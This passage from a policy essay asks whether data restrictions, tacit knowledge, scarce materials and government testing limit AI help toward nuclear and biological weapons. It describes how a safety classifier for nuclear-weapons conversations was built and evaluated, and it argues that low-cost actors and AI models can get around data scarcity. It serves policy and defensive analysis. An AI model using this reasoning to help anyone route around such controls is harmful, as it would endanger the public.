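Automation can shorten the time needed to replace restricted data. If a data set needs 10,000 measurements, a technician who makes 20 a day will take 500 working days, or about two years, but a robot that makes 1,000 a day will take ten days. Restrictions on existing data would therefore cause a much shorter delay for anyone who can use such a robot.

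### Certifying an arsenal and causing harm

Much of the evidence that nuclear test data matter comes from people who had to certify an arsenal and so needed to be very confident that it would work. Someone who wants to cause harm does not have to certify anything and may accept a high risk of failure.

How much confidence an actor needs depends on what is at stake. Suppose an attempt has a chance *p* of success, and brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails. On average, the attempt is worth making if *p*G > (1 − *p*)L, which means *p* > L/(G + L).

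A ferry company might lose 99 times as much from a sinking as it gains from a safe crossing, so it needs to be 99 percent sure that a new boat will float. A traveller with a home-made raft might gain four times as much from reaching the far bank as he would lose by getting wet, so a 20 percent chance that the raft will float is enough for him.

Suppose that a builder using only public knowledge has a 60 percent chance of making something that floats, and that secret test results would raise this to 99 percent. Withholding the results would stop a ferry company, which needs the higher odds, but not a traveller who will accept 60 percent. If public knowledge gave only a 10 percent chance, withholding the results would stop both.

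The usual reply is that people who have never tested a design do not know how likely it is to work. Lawrence Livermore's first designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet Dennis reports that their first two nuclear tests failed. This is good evidence that written knowledge can leave even well-funded experts overconfident. But those designers had deliberately departed from Los Alamos's approach, so their failures don't show that a more cautious design would also have failed.

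Uncertainty should deter some actors more than others. It is a serious problem for an actor that spent years getting scarce material for a single attempt, because L then includes the lost material. It is also a problem for a government that wants a deterrent, because it has to convince its rivals that the weapon works. Uncertainty deters least where attempts take few resources, partly because each failure supplies some of the missing data.

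The experience of the US laboratories therefore shows how much data it takes to guarantee that an arsenal will work. It is much weaker evidence of the minimum someone would need to do harm, and data scarcity is less of a constraint on actors who need only that minimum.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The United States has tried to keep nuclear data scarce since 1946. According to a history of classification published online by the Federation of American Scientists, that year's Atomic Energy Act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. They created a category called Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy's *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information* (1995) defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and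 the use of that material to produce energy.

Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, and it is normally declassified after a set date or event. Restricted Data are "born classified", as FAS puts it, meaning they are secret as soon as they exist. Officials only have to determine that they fit the definition. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), they are never declassified automatically.

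The logic behind the rule is that physical facts do not go out of date. A war plan loses its value when the war ends, but a measurement of how a material behaves will be just as useful to a weapons designer in fifty years. The rule also protects a discovery from the moment it is made, without waiting for an official's decision.

Zhang and Henderson explain that the doctrine covers people who have never seen a secret document, including a student who works something out alone. In 1979 Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to write an article about the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government went to court to stop the article. It conceded that the science was public but objected to the explanation of "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge reluctantly blocked publication. The government dropped the case later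 that year, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine ran the article.

The government has seldom used this power over private citizens. Under current regulations (eCFR), only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify information that someone in the United States has generated privately, and they must do so in writing. The newsletter Secrecy News first reported that this had happened only once, then learned from the department's head of classification that there had been at least one other case.

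Zhang and Henderson think a court might well apply the doctrine to an AI model that pieced together weapons information from public sources. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people have access to such models, and suggest governments might do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon.

### New data and published data

Data is much easier to restrict before publication than afterwards. If each laboratory that holds a data set has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 3 percent with three laboratories and about 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) with 200. Once anyone can download the data, nobody knows who has a copy, and a new restriction mostly affects researchers who obey it.

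When US classification officials decide whether new information is Restricted Data, the regulations in the eCFR require them to consider whether it is already widely known or obvious to knowledgeable observers.

Even after classified nuclear information becomes public, a "no comment" policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) bars people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming its accuracy. If public sources give eight different values for a quantity and only one is right, an outsider might have to rule out the other seven by experiment. An official who confirmed the right one would save them that work. Public data can therefore remain partly secret as long as they are mixed with errors. This protection is weaker than real scarcity, because a careful reader or a capable AI model may be able to reject some of the wrong values without an experiment.

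### Five levels for pathogen data

Biology has had no equivalent of Restricted Data, and scientists have good reason to publish. But at a recent meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of early genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent the use of AI for weapons. In 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a scheme for such controls that sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they would be expected to help an AI model gain dangerous abilities.

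| Level | Condition for access | Examples of security |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Monitoring is optional |
| 1 | Managed access | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Proof of identity | Hardware keys, watermarks in the data |
| 3 | Approval of the intended use | Work inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Screening in advance | Stricter checks inside that environment |

The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0. At the top two levels, researchers would run their programs where the data is stored instead of taking a copy, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers already study health records this way in England, Wales and the United States. Nobody has shown that the method works for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power.

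Like the data exclusion described earlier, the scheme relies on the assumption that a model without the relevant data will be worse at the dangerous task. The two biological models trained without certain viral data support this assumption. Data exclusion works only if every developer chooses to do it, whereas controls at the source would also bind unwilling developers. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers could release their models openly with less risk if the data needed to restore a dangerous ability were hard to get.

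The proposed rules would apply only to newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them. Scientists would classify their planned data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal. The rules would cover private companies as well as laboratories with government grants, which many US research rules do not.

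Restricting data would make it harder for researchers to check each other's work and would slow discovery. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing US committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary. Secure environments are expensive, so they want Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories could use. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives. They concede that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

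The levels are untested, and Bloomfield and colleagues call them hypotheses. They warn that the framework would need revision if large biological models could generalise well enough from limited kinds of data. Models could then infer from public data much of what the upper levels are meant to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic experiments to measure the effect of including or leaving out particular data sets. Sun and colleagues' work on cyclones shows how informative such an experiment can be, though in biology researchers would have to be careful about what they trained and published.

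### Materials and practical skill

Someone with all the relevant data would still need materials, equipment and skill. For nuclear weapons, materials are probably the strongest barrier. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that probably only a state could build a modern weapon, but that other groups might be able to make a crude device from public information. They therefore see access to nuclear material, which governments guard, as the main bottleneck.

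The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, but it is not independent support, because the Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, paid for the workshops that both publications draw on. The view is much older than either publication, though, and international monitoring has long depended on it. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors concentrate on the production of nuclear material because it usually needs large facilities that are hard to hide.

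The Forum notes that biology lacks physical barriers of this kind. Data restrictions would therefore be more valuable in biology, but they are also easier to overcome, because biological experiments are cheaper and less conspicuous than nuclear tests.

Skill is a barrier in both fields. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and documents do not fully record. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons depend on it so heavily that the world could partly "uninvent" them. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew.

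The main evidence is historical. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

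These delays had other causes besides missing skill. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce nuclear material, and the Soviet Union had just been devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi make this point about the Soviet Union in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research. They add that nothing they found rules out a crude device made fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts.

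Their interviews with American designers are more direct evidence about simulation. The designers insisted that the codes did not replace human judgement. Dennis reports that the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people with that level of judgement.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a secret weapons programme. But it makes early failures more likely, raises the cost and slows the work, which gives other governments time to notice and respond. Missing data can have much the same effect.

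Allison and Herzog expect AI to erode this barrier, because a general-purpose model can guide less experienced people through technical work. They cite Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to use new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they have with earlier ones. Allison and Herzog also simulate a race between technologies that help hide a weapons programme and technologies that help detect one. They assume that AI will speed up the hiding, so the simulation explores the consequences of that assumption but doesn't test it.

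### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best public test of whether AI can replace practical skill is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model how biologists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off.

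The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Only 4 of the 77 with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help most with the task of growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with it and 55.3 percent without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded that the comparison was weak. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. When they pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI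 also got further through the tasks, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but is compatible with a smaller, useful one.

Some details support MacKenzie and Spinardi. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants with AI also became less convinced over time that it was helping them. But growing cells, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, proved easier than the researchers had expected, even without AI. And in one of the harder tasks, the models often answered analytical questions incorrectly. Those are errors of explicit knowledge, and newer models are likely to make fewer of them.

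The trial tested models that were more than a year old by late 2026, and AI has improved a lot since then. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and they split the work into separate and sometimes simplified tasks.

Researchers disagree about how far the result applies today. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people think. They also cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That study's tasks were all done on a computer, so it does not contradict the trial. Together, the two results suggest that AI helps novices much more with analysis than with physical work.

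Most tests of new models still measure plans and answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices wrote a laboratory plan with a model's help. Reflection acknowledges that the trial does not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or access to materials, or show whether the plans would work. It has begun early-stage laboratory trials for more capable models.

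### Laboratory robots

A novice's lack of manual skill matters less if a machine can do the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI models direct a two-armed robot. It grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

This continues an older trend. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that anyone with a little training can now use. The barrier posed by tacit knowledge can therefore shrink over time, even if no one becomes more skilled.

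Laboratory robots make data scarcity less of an obstacle by reducing the skill needed to use information and the cost of repeating experiments whose results have been withheld. However, the published demonstrations involve routine procedures in well-equipped laboratories. Someone still has to buy and set up the machine, supply it with materials, and notice experimental errors that the software misses.

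Automation could also make some kinds of control easier. A skilled person can work in any suitable room, but a company that runs an automated laboratory for customers can check who they are and what they have ordered. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, which turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule, as a natural place for such checks. These checks would be much less effective if capable robots became cheap enough for anyone to own.

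This change affects nuclear testing much less, because a robot can help with measurements and calculations but cannot make a nuclear explosion cheap or easy to hide.

### Testing a model without seeing the secrets

An AI company cannot check whether its model has worked out a nuclear secret, because its staff do not know the secret. Government specialists do, but telling the company which of the model's answers were right could reveal classified facts.

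One solution is for the government to do the testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists had been testing a Claude model since April 2024 to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic built a safeguard together. According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. To test the classifier without showing the government any users' conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of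 artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the results.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been concerning, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of them.

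When Anthropic began using the classifier on some of Claude's real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but it does not measure how many real attempts the classifier would miss.

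The scores also measure only how well the classifier recognises a worrying question, not whether Claude could have answered it correctly. Only people with access to the classified facts can find that out, and they may be unable to publish what they learn.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that this lack of information makes it hard for companies to identify how harm might happen, design tests and decide what level of risk is unacceptable. It therefore focused its workshops on whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. Participants could discuss these threats without weapons secrets, although much of the information about protecting facilities is also sensitive. This focus fits the view that material is the main bottleneck, but it leaves open whether a model could work out withheld facts about the weapons themselves.

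Zhang and Henderson point out that private contacts with the government may be enough for a few large companies, but that smaller developers need a clear way to get their models tested. Open-weight models have to be tested before release because nobody can recall them afterward.
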